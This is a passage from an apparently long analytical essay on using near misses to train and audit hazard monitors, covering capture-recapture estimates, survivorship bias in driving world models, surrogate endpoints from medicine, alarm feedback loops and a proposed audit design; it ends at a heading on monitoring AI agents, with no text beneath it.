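Researchers can also compare two sources using capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals. Biologists mark the animals they catch, release them, and check what share of a second catch is marked. For near misses, worker reports can be one catch and camera recordings the other.

Suppose workers report 70 near misses in a year, cameras capture 100, and 32 events appear in both sets. The workers reported 32% of the events that the cameras captured. If they also reported 32% of all the others, their 70 reports imply a total of

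70 × 100 / 32 ≈ 219

The two sources contain 138 different events between them, so about 81 would be missing from both.

This works only if the chance that a worker reports an event has nothing to do with whether a camera captures it. An invented breakdown of the same counts shows how badly the estimate can fail:

| Kind of event | True number | Workers report | Cameras capture | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
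| Conspicuous | 100 | 50 | 60 | 30 |
| Quiet | 400 | 20 | 40 | 2 |
| Total | 500 | 70 | 100 | 32 |

The true total is 500, more than twice the estimate. Screeching tyres in an open aisle attract witnesses and set off cameras, so the two sources tend to contain the same events, which makes both look more complete than they are. But if workers don't bother to report what they know a camera has caught, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high.

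Separate calculations for the two kinds of event give the right answers, 100 and 400. But the second figure depends on only two matches. With one match the estimate would be 800, and with three it would be 267. Staff have to decide which reports and recordings describe the same event, and a single mistake could change the estimate by that much.

### Weighting what remains

A builder who has an estimate of *R* can weight each recorded event by 1/*R*. If the log captures half of one kind of near miss and a tenth of another, their weights are 2 and 10. Multiplying each weight by *E* gives the full correction from the forklift and height example, although both probabilities were known in that example.

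Real estimates of *R* can be too imprecise to use this way. For the chemical operators' recoveries, the estimate of 9% gives a weight of 11, but the 95% range for the weight is about 4 to 50. At a weight of 50, a few reports could determine a monitor's whole test score. A builder can compare two monitors using several weights within the range. If the preferred monitor changes with the weight, the data aren't enough to choose between them.

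Weighting also relies on recorded events resembling unrecorded ones of the same kind. If operators report only the mistakes that broke something, giving those reports more weight won't teach a monitor about the mistakes they corrected before anything broke. Combining sources can reduce this problem. Wu, Flannagan and colleagues (2024) merged naturalistic driving data with records of how vehicles moved before real crashes, and each source contributed events that the other lacked. They weighted the combined data to represent American rear-end crashes of every severity.

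Reweighting the data cannot restore a type of near miss that is missing from every source. If none of the 100-Car vehicles had carried side radar, for example, researchers would have had to install it and collect more data.

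## What a monitor learns from events that ended safely

Weighting corrects how often each kind of near miss appears in the training data, but it can't correct what a network learns from near misses that all ended safely. Training adjusts the network until its outputs match the labels, but nothing in this procedure identifies which part of an example is the danger. If some other feature separates near misses from ordinary driving equally well, the network may learn that feature instead.

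### Learning the reaction instead of the danger

The feature a monitor is most likely to learn in place of the hazard is the driver's evasive manoeuvre. In the taxi clips of Kataoka and colleagues, every near miss involved braking, steering or a similar reaction. When a car brakes hard, its nose dips and the scene ahead stops growing larger. A network could classify most of these clips correctly by detecting those signs. It would then raise its alarm only after the driver had reacted, and would give no alarm if the driver was asleep. It would also do better on near-crashes than on crashes, since drivers in the 100-Car study reacted in 95% of near-crashes and 66% of crashes.

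Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Trajectory Is Safer?*, trained a model called FutureRisk with and without labels based on evasive manoeuvres. FutureRisk scores four-second recordings of simulated traffic by how close a car came to an unsafe state. One part of the model learns when a "critical event" happens, which is either a collision or a moment when one of the two road users brakes or swerves harder than in 95% of the measurements for that type of encounter.

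| | With critical-event labels | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve for collisions | 0.793 | 0.821 |
| Correlation with the strength of the manoeuvre, in recordings without a collision | 0.276 | 0.082 |

The labels made the model better at ranking how hard people braked or swerved, but slightly worse at telling collisions from safe recordings. On a second data set, they barely changed how well it recognised collisions. Luo and colleagues count the better ranking as a benefit because they use the strength of the manoeuvre to represent severity. But drivers often react more or less strongly than the danger requires. The 95% cut-off also marks the hardest 5% of manoeuvres in any data set, even one in which nothing dangerous happened.

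Builders can reduce this problem by labelling when the danger appeared instead of when the driver reacted. *Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge* (2025) presents videos in which several annotators marked a "time of alert", the earliest point at which an attentive person could tell that danger was coming. They marked accidents and near-collisions in the same way, which suits a monitor because it has to warn before anyone knows how the event will end.

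*Leveraging Deep Learning and Multimodal Large Language Models for Near-Miss Detection* describes networks that sort dashcam footage into crashes, near misses and normal driving. The best network classified 90% of single frames correctly, but the best result for whole events was 77%. This kind of training penalises a network for labelling a near miss as a crash, although both should trigger the same warning.

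### Learning that danger resolves

A monitor can't learn to predict how an event will end from near misses alone. Suppose a builder trains it on 1,000 near misses to predict whether each will end in a collision. It can be right every time by always predicting no collision. This is survivorship bias, the error of learning only from cases that ended well because the others are missing. The monitor can learn about *D*, the chance of a dangerous event, from near misses, but it can't learn about *E*, the escalation probability, without accidents for comparison. A monitor that only has to tell near misses from ordinary driving avoids this problem, because near misses are labeled "dangerous" however they ended.

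Driving world models have to predict how events end. Given a picture of the road and a path for the car, a model generates a video of what would happen if the car followed that path. A self-driving car could use these videos to compare paths before choosing one.

In *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison tested two existing world models, Vista and GEM, on 100 real accidents filmed from a car involved in the crash. Each model received one frame from shortly before the collision and the path the car took, but no information about how other road users would move. The researchers watched the generated videos and noted which contained a collision. They also tested a new model that they had trained on both accident videos and routine driving.

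| | Vista | GEM | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions predicted, starting 0.5 seconds before impact | 9% | 12% | 86% |
| False collisions in safe clips from the same collection | 2% | 2% | 8% |

The most common reason Vista and GEM failed to generate the collision was that the car left the path it was supposed to follow, for example by stopping. In other videos, the gap between the vehicles stopped closing. These two patterns accounted for nearly two thirds of the 100 scenes. In one accident, a van crossed in front of the car and the two collided. The van vanished in Vista's video, and the car stopped in GEM's.

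The results show that Vista and GEM tend to generate safe endings for scenes that are about to end in a crash. They are weaker evidence about the effect of training on near misses, because both models learned mostly from routine driving, which contains few dangerous moments of any kind. The models may have failed because such scenes were unfamiliar. To find out whether training on near misses makes a model predict safe endings, researchers would have to train one on many near misses and no crashes.

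The new model had advantages besides being trained on crashes. Its training data included other videos from the same accident collection, and its training gave extra weight to the parts of the picture that contained other road users. The recorded path may also have revealed the answer. At ordinary frame rates, a 25-frame video that starts half a second before impact continues past it, so the path could include the sudden stop that the impact caused, which is information a monitor in a moving car would not have in advance.

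The 8% rate of false collisions comes from 50 clips, so the true rate could be from about 3% to 19%. The result does show that the model hadn't simply learned that this kind of footage ends in a crash. On 100 clips from an ordinary driving collection, the rate was no higher than 1%. Even 1% could be too high for a live alarm, because a monitor that predicted every three seconds would raise 12 false alarms an hour at that rate, and 96 at 8%. The safe clips also showed routine driving rather than close calls. A model that generated a collision whenever two vehicles came close would do well on this test and badly on real near misses.

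A small field test avoided the problem with the path. In six trials, the researchers moved a pedestrian dummy across the route of a slow-moving van and used the models to choose between braking and driving on. Once the dummy had started to cross, the new model selected braking in all 30 decisions, while Vista selected it in nine. Before the dummy moved, the new model braked unnecessarily in three of 30 decisions, and Vista never did.

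### Labels that repeat a model's mistakes

Builders without labels sometimes get them from another model. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (Karim, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that labels a video a crash if a classifier gives it a crash probability above 0.5, and a near miss if the probability is between 0.4 and 0.5.

That probability measures the classifier's confidence that it has detected a crash, not how close the vehicles came to one. A blurred video of a real crash might score 0.45, while a sharp video of two cars missing each other by inches might score 0.05. Using these labels for both training and testing is circular, because the monitor is trained to imitate the classifier and then scored on how well it does so.

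Suppose a collection contains 100 real near misses, 30 of them at night. The classifier scores 40 of the daytime near misses, none of the night ones, and 40 harmless videos between 0.4 and 0.5, so these 80 videos are labeled near misses. A monitor that reproduced these labels perfectly would have 100% recall and precision when tested against them. But it would catch only 40% of the real near misses, none of them at night, and half of its alarms would be false.

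Luo and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. One of their data sets, Bench2Drive, had no collision labels, so they counted a recording as a collision if the outlines of two road users overlapped. An older method that takes time to collision as its input had an area under the ROC curve of 0.990 on these labels, but only 0.662 on a data set with independent collision labels. Luo and colleagues mark the higher figure as circular, because the method's input defines the label.

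Choosing near misses by a model's score, as Li and colleagues propose in *Simulating the Unseen*, can also make the data seem more informative than they are. In their analysis, if crashes occur in a share *p* of *N* recorded moments, the typical error in an estimate of *p*, as a fraction of its true value, is about

1/√(*Np*)

With 100 crashes, *Np* is 100 and the typical error is 10%. If the selected near misses occur in a share α of the moments, the formula becomes

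1/√(*N*(*p* + α))

Adding 9,900 near misses to the 100 crashes reduces the error to 1%, but this is the error in *p* + α, the combined rate of crashes and selected near misses. To get the crash rate from it, a researcher still needs to know what fraction of the combined events are crashes. The researcher can estimate that fraction only from the 100 crashes, which again gives an error of about 10%.

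### Training on normal driving or on crashes

Two comparisons from 2026 give an idea of what GSSM, the measure that learns from normal driving, loses by never seeing a crash.

In October, Luo and colleagues compared GSSM with FutureRisk on 1,656 recordings from DeepAccident, a collection of simulated traffic that includes crashes. FutureRisk had trained on other recordings from the same collection, including collisions. The researchers also applied both to Bench2Drive, which neither had trained on.

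| | GSSM | FutureRisk |
|---|---|---|
| DeepAccident, area under the ROC curve | 0.567 | 0.793 |
| DeepAccident, area under the precision-recall curve | 0.226 | 0.490 |
| Bench2Drive, area under the ROC curve | 0.817 | 0.827 |

About a fifth of the DeepAccident recordings contain a collision, so random scores would have an area of about 0.20 under the precision-recall curve. GSSM scored barely higher than that, far behind FutureRisk. But the gap probably reflects more than the value of training on crashes. Simulated cars may crash in ways that real ones don't, and FutureRisk had already been exposed to this simulation. FutureRisk also scores each recording in hindsight, with any impact included, which a monitor can't do. On Bench2Drive its lead over GSSM almost disappeared, even though the labels came from the same overlap test that the researchers had used to build FutureRisk's training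 targets.

Real crashes are a better test. In *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on 180 conflicts and 129 safe stretches of driving from the 100-Car study. The conflicts included crashes and near-crashes, but presumably most were near-crashes, as in the original data.

The network learned by comparing pairs of moments. In some pairs, both moments came from the same conflict and the later one counted as more dangerous. In others, a moment from a conflict counted as more dangerous than a moment from safe driving. The researchers created further pairs by changing one quantity in a recorded moment, for instance by shrinking the gap between two vehicles. If the network gives two moments the scores *u* and *v*, the probability it assigns to the first being more dangerous is

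1/(1 + e^(*v* − *u*))

If the first moment scores two points higher than the second, for example, it has an 88% probability of being the more dangerous one. Training raises this probability for whichever moment in the pair is labeled as worse.

This design guards against two of the faults described above. The network receives the vehicles' sizes, speeds, directions and separation, but not their acceleration, so it can't detect braking directly. Training also pushes the score at the end of each conflict towards the same high value, apparently whether the conflict ended in a crash or a near-crash. It therefore doesn't teach the network to lower its score because a conflict will end safely.

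The researchers then tested the network on crashes from SHRP 2, the larger driving study, which they had not used to train it. Across settings that detected 90% to 100% of the crashes, the network's false-alarm rate averaged 14%, compared with 24% for GSSM. At 90% recall, both had a precision of about 94%. With precision held to at least 90%, the network's warnings came up to 6.0 seconds before impact on average, compared with up to 2.6 seconds for GSSM.

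This is direct evidence that a monitor trained largely on near-crashes can recognise crashes recorded in a different study. Most SHRP 2 crashes were minor, however, so the result may not hold for severe accidents. The long warning times may also overstate how early the network detects danger. In training, even the first moment of a conflict recording was labelled as more dangerous than any moment of safe driving, so the network may have learned what traffic usually looks like around conflicts. An alarm six seconds before impact may therefore come before anything dangerous has happened. The examples of safe driving also excluded braking above 1.5 metres per second squared, so the network never learned that firmer braking can be harmless.

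Fine-tuning GSSM on the same kind of evidence, pairs from the 100-Car conflicts, helped very little. Its average false-alarm rate on other 100-Car events fell from 17.2% to 16.8%, compared with 2.9% for the new network. GSSM still measured danger by how rare a gap was, which probably limited how much it could learn from the conflicts.

### What text classifiers predict

Software that reads near-miss reports usually predicts something other than harm. The classifier that Bugalia and colleagues built, for instance, sorts reports into unsafe acts, unsafe conditions and good observations. A report can belong under any of these without making an accident more likely. The researchers also list nine earlier studies of safety reports, only one of which used near misses. Three of the nine illustrate the range:

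| Reports | Number | What the software predicted | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses in metro construction in Wuhan, China | 3,280 | Which of 170 categories applied | 0.87 |
| Accidents recorded by the US workplace safety regulator | 1,000 | Which of 11 accident types occurred | 0.67 |
| Incidents at an international oil and gas company | 90,000 | Type of incident | 0.72 |
| The same oil and gas incidents | 90,000 | Which of two levels of severity applied | 0.83 |

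The severity prediction comes closest to what a hazard monitor needs. But people write incident reports after the event, and a report that mentions an ambulance reveals how serious the injury was. The writer of a near-miss report knows that nobody was hurt and may not describe what could have happened. None of the nine studies predicted later accidents. To train a monitor to predict them, a builder would have to link each report to what happened at the same site over the following weeks.

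Bugalia and colleagues want to use classifiers more modestly, to help managers get through large numbers of reports. Workers lose interest in reporting if managers don't analyse the reports and respond promptly. A good classifier could therefore raise *R*, the recording probability, even though it can't recognise danger.

### Adding real crashes

Near misses don't show how accidents end, so a builder can add real crashes to the training data. The new world model in *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* learned from 6,194 crash clips, about 40% of its training clips before the researchers repeated some to balance the data. Dashcams provide such footage for roads, but a builder of warehouse or refinery monitors is unlikely to find thousands of accident videos.

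A network trained on a handful of crashes and many near misses may learn little from the crashes. If a builder adds 20 crashes to 2,000 near misses, a network that predicts a safe ending for every event will be right 99% of the time, so learning from the crashes would barely improve its accuracy. The builder can give each crash a hundred times the weight of a near miss, but the network may then memorise incidental details of the 20 videos, such as the colour of a lorry. With so few crashes, it is safer to train the network to recognise people, vehicles and closing gaps from the near misses, and use the crashes to set something simple, such as the alarm threshold.

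Near misses provide a lot of data, but mostly about common events. *BADAS* (2025) describes a model that predicts collisions from dashcam video, and reports that more data improved it substantially, with no sign of the gains leveling off. But the model did much worse on rare kinds of collision, which the researchers attribute to training data dominated by collisions between vehicles. More near misses from the same cameras would probably have the same imbalance. To improve warnings of rare dangers, developers have to look specifically for near misses that involve them.

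### Adding generated crashes

Simulation can produce any kind of crash, but it is a poor substitute for real events. When Li, Zhong and colleagues trained their network only on simulated conflicts, its false-alarm rate on real driving averaged about 80% at high recall. Adding simulated conflicts to a small set of real events reduced the average false-alarm rate from 29% to about 17%, but adding them to a larger set made almost no difference.

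The result may have been poor partly because every simulated vehicle used the same formula for keeping its distance, unlike real drivers. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes CrashSim, a system intended to make generated crashes more lifelike. CrashSim starts from a recording of ordinary city driving. An AI model that interprets images and text picks out a nearby vehicle that could plausibly cause a crash. CrashSim then searches a small library of reconstructed SHRP 2 crashes for a similar case and uses that case's timing and relative motion to steer a generator trained on normal traffic.

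The library made the generated drivers behave more realistically. Emergency responses such as hard braking took up 32% of the sequence leading to the collision in real crashes, 22% in CrashSim's crashes, and 12% in CrashSim's crashes without the library. The mix of crash types was also fairly close to reality. About 9% of the generated crashes would have to change category to match the real proportions across five broad categories, compared with 28% without the model that interprets the scene.

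Peng and colleagues used CrashSim to build nuCrash, a collection of more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes, and tested five programs that plan a self-driving car's route through traffic. The programs differed far more on nuCrash than on ordinary driving, which makes it useful for exposing weaknesses. The researchers leave training on nuCrash to future work, so there is no evidence yet that it would improve a hazard monitor.

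Generated crashes also reflect the limits of the recordings they start from. CrashSim produces too many lane-change crashes because its starting scenes contain many cars in adjacent lanes. Those scenes are all urban, so a builder who needs an example of a sleeping driver drifting off a country road would have to find suitable recordings or script the event by hand.

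## What an audit on near misses can and cannot prove

An auditor has to measure how well a monitor works, however it was trained. A monitor trained entirely on generated crashes would be acceptable if it flagged nearly every accident in a large test on real ones. Training on excellent near-miss data doesn't guarantee that a monitor would pass that test, which is hard to run because it's hard to find enough real accidents.

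Suppose an auditor obtains recordings of 30 severe accidents that the builder has never used, and the monitor flags all 30. A monitor that misses a share *m* of accidents would do this with probability (1 − *m*)^30, which is 5% when *m* is 9.5%. At 95% confidence, the monitor may therefore miss up to 9.5% of accidents. If it had missed one of the 30, the limit would be about 15%. To show that it misses no more than 1%, the auditor would need 299 accidents with no misses. Moving vehicles kill about 22 workers a year in Great Britain, so 299 such deaths take more than 13 years to accumulate.

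Near misses are much easier to collect than crashes. If the monitor flags 95% of 2,000 near misses, the margin of error is only about one percentage point, but that margin applies only to recall on near misses. Adding a few crashes to the test set helps little. GSSM's test set had only 110 crashes, so even a perfect score would not have ruled out a miss rate of up to 2.7% for crashes.

### From near misses to accidents

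Suppose a monitor flags 97% of dangerous events in which somebody reacts and 60% of those in which nobody does. Drivers in the 100-Car study reacted in 95% of near-crashes and 66% of crashes. At those rates, the monitor's recall would be

- on near misses, 0.95 × 97% + 0.05 × 60% = 95%
- on crashes, 0.66 × 97% + 0.34 × 60% = 84%

The monitor misses crashes about three times as often as near misses, and collecting more near misses would not reveal this.

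An auditor who notes whether anyone reacted can correct the score. Of 2,000 near misses, 1,900 would include a reaction, and the monitor would flag 1,843 of those and 60 of the other 100. The auditor weights each event with a reaction by 0.66/0.95, or about 0.7, and each event without one by 0.34/0.05, or 6.8. The weighted recall is 84%, the same as for crashes. The margin of error grows from about one point to 3.3 because a third of the score now depends on 100 events.

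The auditor also needs to know the mix of accidents. The figure of 66% comes from 69 mostly minor crashes, so the true share could be from about 55% to 77%. That would put the monitor's recall between 80% and 88%. Severe accidents may have a different mix. In the serious truck crashes that Knipling examined, 43.8% of truck drivers took no avoiding action, and with that mix recall would be 81%.

Reweighting gives the right answer only if, within each class, the monitor flags near misses and crashes equally often. In the class where the driver didn't react, most near misses may involve drivers who glanced at a phone, while many of the crashes involve drivers who were asleep. If the monitor flags 60% of the near misses in this class but only 40% of the crashes, its true recall across all crashes is 78%, but the weighted score is still 84%. The auditor could separate phone use from sleep, but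 narrower classes contain fewer events. If a class has ten near misses and the monitor flags six, its recall in that class could be anywhere from 26% to 88%.

Selective recording can cause the same problem within a class if the near misses that reach the log are easier to detect than the rest. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) proposes a method for evaluating a model when the mix of cases changes and outcomes are known only for selected cases. In healthcare tests, the method tracked performance in use more reliably than methods that correct for only one of these problems.

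### Choosing the classes

Davis, Hourdos and Xiong, in *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions*, offer a principled way to choose classes. They separate the background conditions of an encounter, such as speeds and distances, from the evasive action. For each set of conditions, there is a smallest action that would prevent a crash, unless the crash is unavoidable. Events can then be grouped by how hard someone needed to brake instead of how hard they did. An invented example shows how this affects the mix:

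| Braking needed | Encounters | Drivers who brake too little | Crashes | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 990 |
| Hard | 100 | 20% | 20 | 80 |

Encounters that need only gentle braking produce 93% of the near misses but a third of the crashes. The third column gives the escalation probability, *E*, for any crash.

The model also gives a reason to expect about equal recall for near misses and crashes within a class if the auditor cuts each recording just before the driver could respond. A near miss and a crash that begin under the same conditions differ only in what the driver does next, so the cut recordings give the monitor the same information. This reasoning fails if the conditions leave out something that affects both the driver's response and what the sensors record. For instance, a sleeping driver may already be drifting before another vehicle appears.

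An auditor needs fewer assumptions to draw conclusions about accidents from a bad result on near misses than from a good one. To conclude that a monitor will catch most accidents, the auditor has to assume that its recall on near misses carries over to accidents in every class that produces many of them. The auditor needs that assumption for only one such class to conclude that the monitor will miss many accidents.

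### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have a well-developed theory of this problem. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as blood pressure, that they use in place of an outcome such as survival because it changes sooner or is easier to measure.

A surrogate measure can improve while patients do worse. Extra heartbeats after a heart attack signal a higher risk of sudden death, so doctors expected drugs that suppress them to save lives. A trial tested two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1,498 patients whose extra beats were known to respond to treatment. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

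*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) describes it as a common misunderstanding that a strong association with the outcome makes a surrogate a valid replacement. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, trace the first formal test of validity to the statistician Ross Prentice in 1989. Let *Z* be the treatment, *S* the surrogate and *T* the true outcome. Apart from predicting the outcome, the surrogate has to capture the treatment's whole effect on it:

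*P*(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = *P*(*T* | *S*)

This simplifies Prentice's criterion, which concerns the rate of events over time. It means that if you already know the surrogate, knowing whether the patient was treated doesn't help you predict the outcome. For a hazard monitor, *Z* is whether the alarms are on, *S* is the number of near misses and *T* is the number of severe accidents.

Suppose a large site has 1,000 near misses and four severe accidents over several years. Two of the accidents begin like the near misses. In the other two, a machine reverses over someone nobody has seen, a kind of event that leaves no near misses in the log. A monitor halves the near misses and the accidents that begin like them, but does not prevent the other kind, leaving 500 near misses and three accidents. A site half the size with no monitor also has 500 near misses, but only two accidents. The criterion fails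 because the two sites have the same surrogate, the near-miss count, but different accident risks. A manager at the first site who assumed that accidents had halved along with near misses would be wrong, because accidents fell only from four to three.

Knipling (2015), in *Naturalistic Driving, Unnaturalistic Science*, draws the medical comparison when criticising the use of recorded driving events to study fatigue in truck drivers. In one study of working hours, four of the 2,197 events were crashes. A review of driving videos found that drivers were most alert during such events and least alert in the control periods. If that is typical, a rule that made drivers less tired could leave the number of events unchanged or raise it.

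Prentice's criterion is hard to apply because checking it requires data on the true outcome. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls the criterion conceptually important but of limited practical use. Weir and Taylor describe later methods that pool many trials and check whether treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate also have a larger effect on the outcome. Doing the same for monitors would require data on how near misses and accidents changed at many sites after each installed one. The studies of mines and hard braking compare places with more and fewer near misses, but they don't measure what happens to accidents when someone reduces the near misses.

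### Alarms change the records

Once the alarms are live, people's responses to them change the records an auditor would use to test the monitor. Suppose 50 dangerous events in a year would end in a collision without the monitor. It flags 45 of them, a recall of 90%, and operators respond in time to prevent 36 of the collisions. The records then contain 14 collisions, nine with an alarm and five without, so recall on recorded collisions is 64%. If operators had responded in time to all 45 alarms, the records would contain only the five collisions the monitor missed, and its measured recall would be zero.

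The 36 prevented collisions are recorded as near misses or apparent false alarms, so the near-miss count can rise because the monitor works. If the builder retrains the monitor on these records to predict collisions, the monitor will learn that 36 events it had correctly flagged were safe.

Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe how a model can become a victim of its own success. In their example, a model predicts a dangerous fall in blood pressure within six hours in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Staff give fluids and a steroid, the fall doesn't happen, and the model seems to have overestimated the risk. They recommend recording how often staff follow the model's advice, because if staff usually follow it, a drop in apparent accuracy may be a sign of success.

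*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that good accuracy can also hide harm. If an alarm startled a forklift driver into braking so hard that the load fell on someone, the records would show a correct warning followed by an injury.

### Silent running and randomised alarms

An auditor can prevent this feedback by running the monitor silently, so that it records its alarms but nobody sees or hears them. *AI as an intervention* recommends testing medical AI in silent trials that also use a surrogate, an early outcome that correlates with the one that matters. A silent trial of a hazard monitor would record near misses unaffected by its alarms, but still very few accidents, and it couldn't show whether people would respond well to the alarms.

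If the alarms are already in use, testing the monitor only on events in which nobody responded gives a biased estimate of its performance. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025) explain in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* that people tend to intervene in the cases that look most dangerous, so the remaining cases aren't typical. An auditor can avoid the bias by pausing the intervention, or by choosing at random who receives it and testing the monitor on those who don't.

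Using only the group without the intervention wastes half the data in an evenly divided trial, but simply averaging the results from both groups can favour the worse model. If the intervention prevents harm, Chen and colleagues' formula penalises a model that gives high scores to the people the intervention helps most. Among monitors, this would penalise the one best at flagging preventable accidents. Chen and colleagues therefore reweight the treated group to resemble the people who would have come to harm without treatment, and those who wouldn't. In tests on synthetic and real medical data, this led to better choices between models than using the untreated group alone.

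A large hospital trial shows how randomised alarms work and the harm that withholding them can do. Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, tested a sepsis alert on 45 wards in Saudi Arabia. The software issued an alert if a patient had at least two of low blood pressure, fast breathing and reduced alertness. According to the protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (2021), every ward began with the alerts hidden. Every two months, another five wards, in random order, began to show them.

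Among 60,055 patients, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower when staff could see the alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). Some patients on the silent wards therefore probably died because nobody saw their alerts. Hiding the alerts was still defensible because it was unclear beforehand whether they would help. Two earlier trials in intensive care had found no benefit from sepsis screening, and another study had linked alerts to more antibiotic use and more bowel infections. The design also ensured that every ward eventually had the alerts.

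People can respond to an alert without preventing any harm. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of a kidney-injury alert with 2,208 hospital patients. Doctors who received the alert diagnosed and treated more kidney injury, but the patients' kidney function and other outcomes didn't improve. Similarly, a hazard monitor could make drivers brake more often without reducing injuries.

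Few workplaces could run a trial large enough to measure a monitor's effect on deaths. Suppose half the workers in a trial had a monitor that halved their risk of every kind of fatal accident. The trial would need about 65 deaths for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. At Britain's average rate of 0.37 deaths per 100,000 workers a year, that would take more than 23 million worker-years.

A trial could use near misses as its outcome instead, but how hard it is to justify withholding alarms depends on *E*. With the probabilities in the earlier invented example, withholding 1,000 correct alarms could lead to up to one severe accident in the forklift aisles and up to 50 in work at height. Randomly withholding alarms is therefore easiest to justify for the hazards that matter least to an audit of severe accidents.

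Researchers have proposed silencing a monitor only for a small group or a short period. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes hold-out sets, in which some people receive standard treatment whatever the model predicts, and notes that these are difficult to implement. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) suggests repeating a short test at regular intervals to check whether predictions are changing outcomes. Either approach would be hard to justify for a monitor already known to prevent deaths.

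### A fleet study that stops at near misses

Zhang, Guillen and colleagues (2025), in *Use ADAS Data to Predict Near-Miss Events*, followed 354 commercial drivers in Ireland for a year, over more than eight million kilometres. They predicted each driver's weekly number of near misses and propose using that number to set insurance premiums. Near misses are frequent enough to model, but several features of the study limit what it can show about accidents.

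Three of the six kinds of event that counted as near misses were warnings from the vehicle's driver-assistance system about a possible collision, leaving the lane, or following too closely. The lane warning also sounded when a driver changed lanes without indicating. Testing that system on this log would give a recall of 100% for these three kinds of event, because they entered the log only when the system gave a warning. The other three were harsh braking, harsh acceleration and driving at least 20 kilometres per hour over the limit, all of which can happen with no other road user nearby.

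Some of the counts are hard to believe. One driver-week had 3,996 harsh accelerations, each above 6 metres per second squared. At that acceleration, a vehicle reaches 100 kilometres per hour in under five seconds, which is unlikely with the fleet's 1.5 to 2.3 litre engines. A faulty sensor is a more plausible explanation.

All the drivers received feedback on their driving and attended coaching every three months, so the data come from people who were being taught to avoid these events. Without a group of uncoached drivers for comparison, the study can't show how much the coaching changed the drivers' behaviour, or whether it made them safer or only better at avoiding warnings.

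The data also included each driver's at-fault insurance claims, from none to two, but the researchers didn't test whether their predictions matched those claims. Even perfect forecasts of near misses might not match claims, and these forecasts were far from perfect. When predicting the total number of near misses for drivers it hadn't seen, the model that best fitted the data was typically off by about 300 events a week, compared with 47 for a simpler model.

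### What health authorities ask for

Auditors of hazard monitors could adapt health authorities' rules and guidance on surrogates. The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service on treatments, accepts surrogates on conditions that Weir and Taylor set out. A company must provide evidence that the surrogate predicts the final outcome, explain how it quantified the relationship, and explore the uncertainty. NICE's technical guidance adds that an association between the surrogate and the final outcome among individual patients isn't enough by itself. IQWiG, a German institute with a similar role, sets numerical cut-offs for the strength of the relationship.

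Guidance on testing AI in use is less complete. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British project that first ran its software silently, in line with guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists. The results went into a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. But *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues that found no formal guidance for silent evaluation of AI in healthcare. Balcarcel and colleagues add that TRIPOD+AI, the reporting guideline for medical prediction models, doesn't require researchers to report how treatment prompted by a model might affect its later performance.

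Monitoring after approval also appears uncommon. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a finding that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration included a plan for it.

### An audit design

An audit should start from the decision it is meant to support. Li and colleagues observe in their hard-braking study that a surrogate's validity depends on whether it leads to the same conclusion as crashes would, and therefore on what it is used for. Near misses might be enough to choose between two monitors but not to decide that either can replace a human lookout.

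For a decision about severe accidents, the auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Set aside every available recording of a real severe accident before training begins. The builder must not use them to train the monitor or to set its alarm threshold.
2. Divide near misses into classes by type of event, the action needed to avoid harm, and whether anyone reacted. Collect them while the monitor is silent, and report recall and its margin of error for each class.
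3. Estimate each class's share of severe accidents from an outside source, such as national accident records, and calculate the weighted recall.
4. State the transfer assumption, which is that the monitor flags accidents and near misses in the same class equally often. List any class of accident that has no near misses, because the assumption can't cover it.
5. Run the monitor on the accidents set aside in the first step, and compare the result with the weighted recall.

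Thirty accidents are enough for a rough check in the last step. If the weighted recall is 84%, the monitor should miss about five of them. The auditor might decide in advance to reject the assumption if the monitor misses nine or more, which would happen only about 4% of the time if recall on accidents were 84%. The check would reject the assumption about 90% of the time if the true recall were 60%, but only 57% of the time if it were 70%, and about 20% of the time if it were 78%.

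Suppose the monitor misses six. The auditor could then report that the monitor flagged 97% of near misses with a reaction and 60% of those without, and that if these rates also apply to accidents, it will flag about 84% of them. The report should add that the results on the 30 accidents are consistent with this estimate, but would probably not have shown it if the monitor's true recall were only 78%.

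Weir and Taylor recommend that health authorities make more use of conditional approval, in which a treatment approved on a surrogate is reassessed once trials have measured the final outcome. A regulator could likewise approve a monitor on near misses and require every site that uses it to share recordings of severe accidents, along with any alarms and how people responded. Those recordings would under-represent the accidents that the monitor had helped to prevent, so the auditor would also need recordings from sites without live alarms. With 300 accident recordings from sites without live alarms, the auditor could measure recall on accidents to within about four percentage points and would no longer need the transfer assumption.

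## Near misses of AI agents as data for the monitors that watch them

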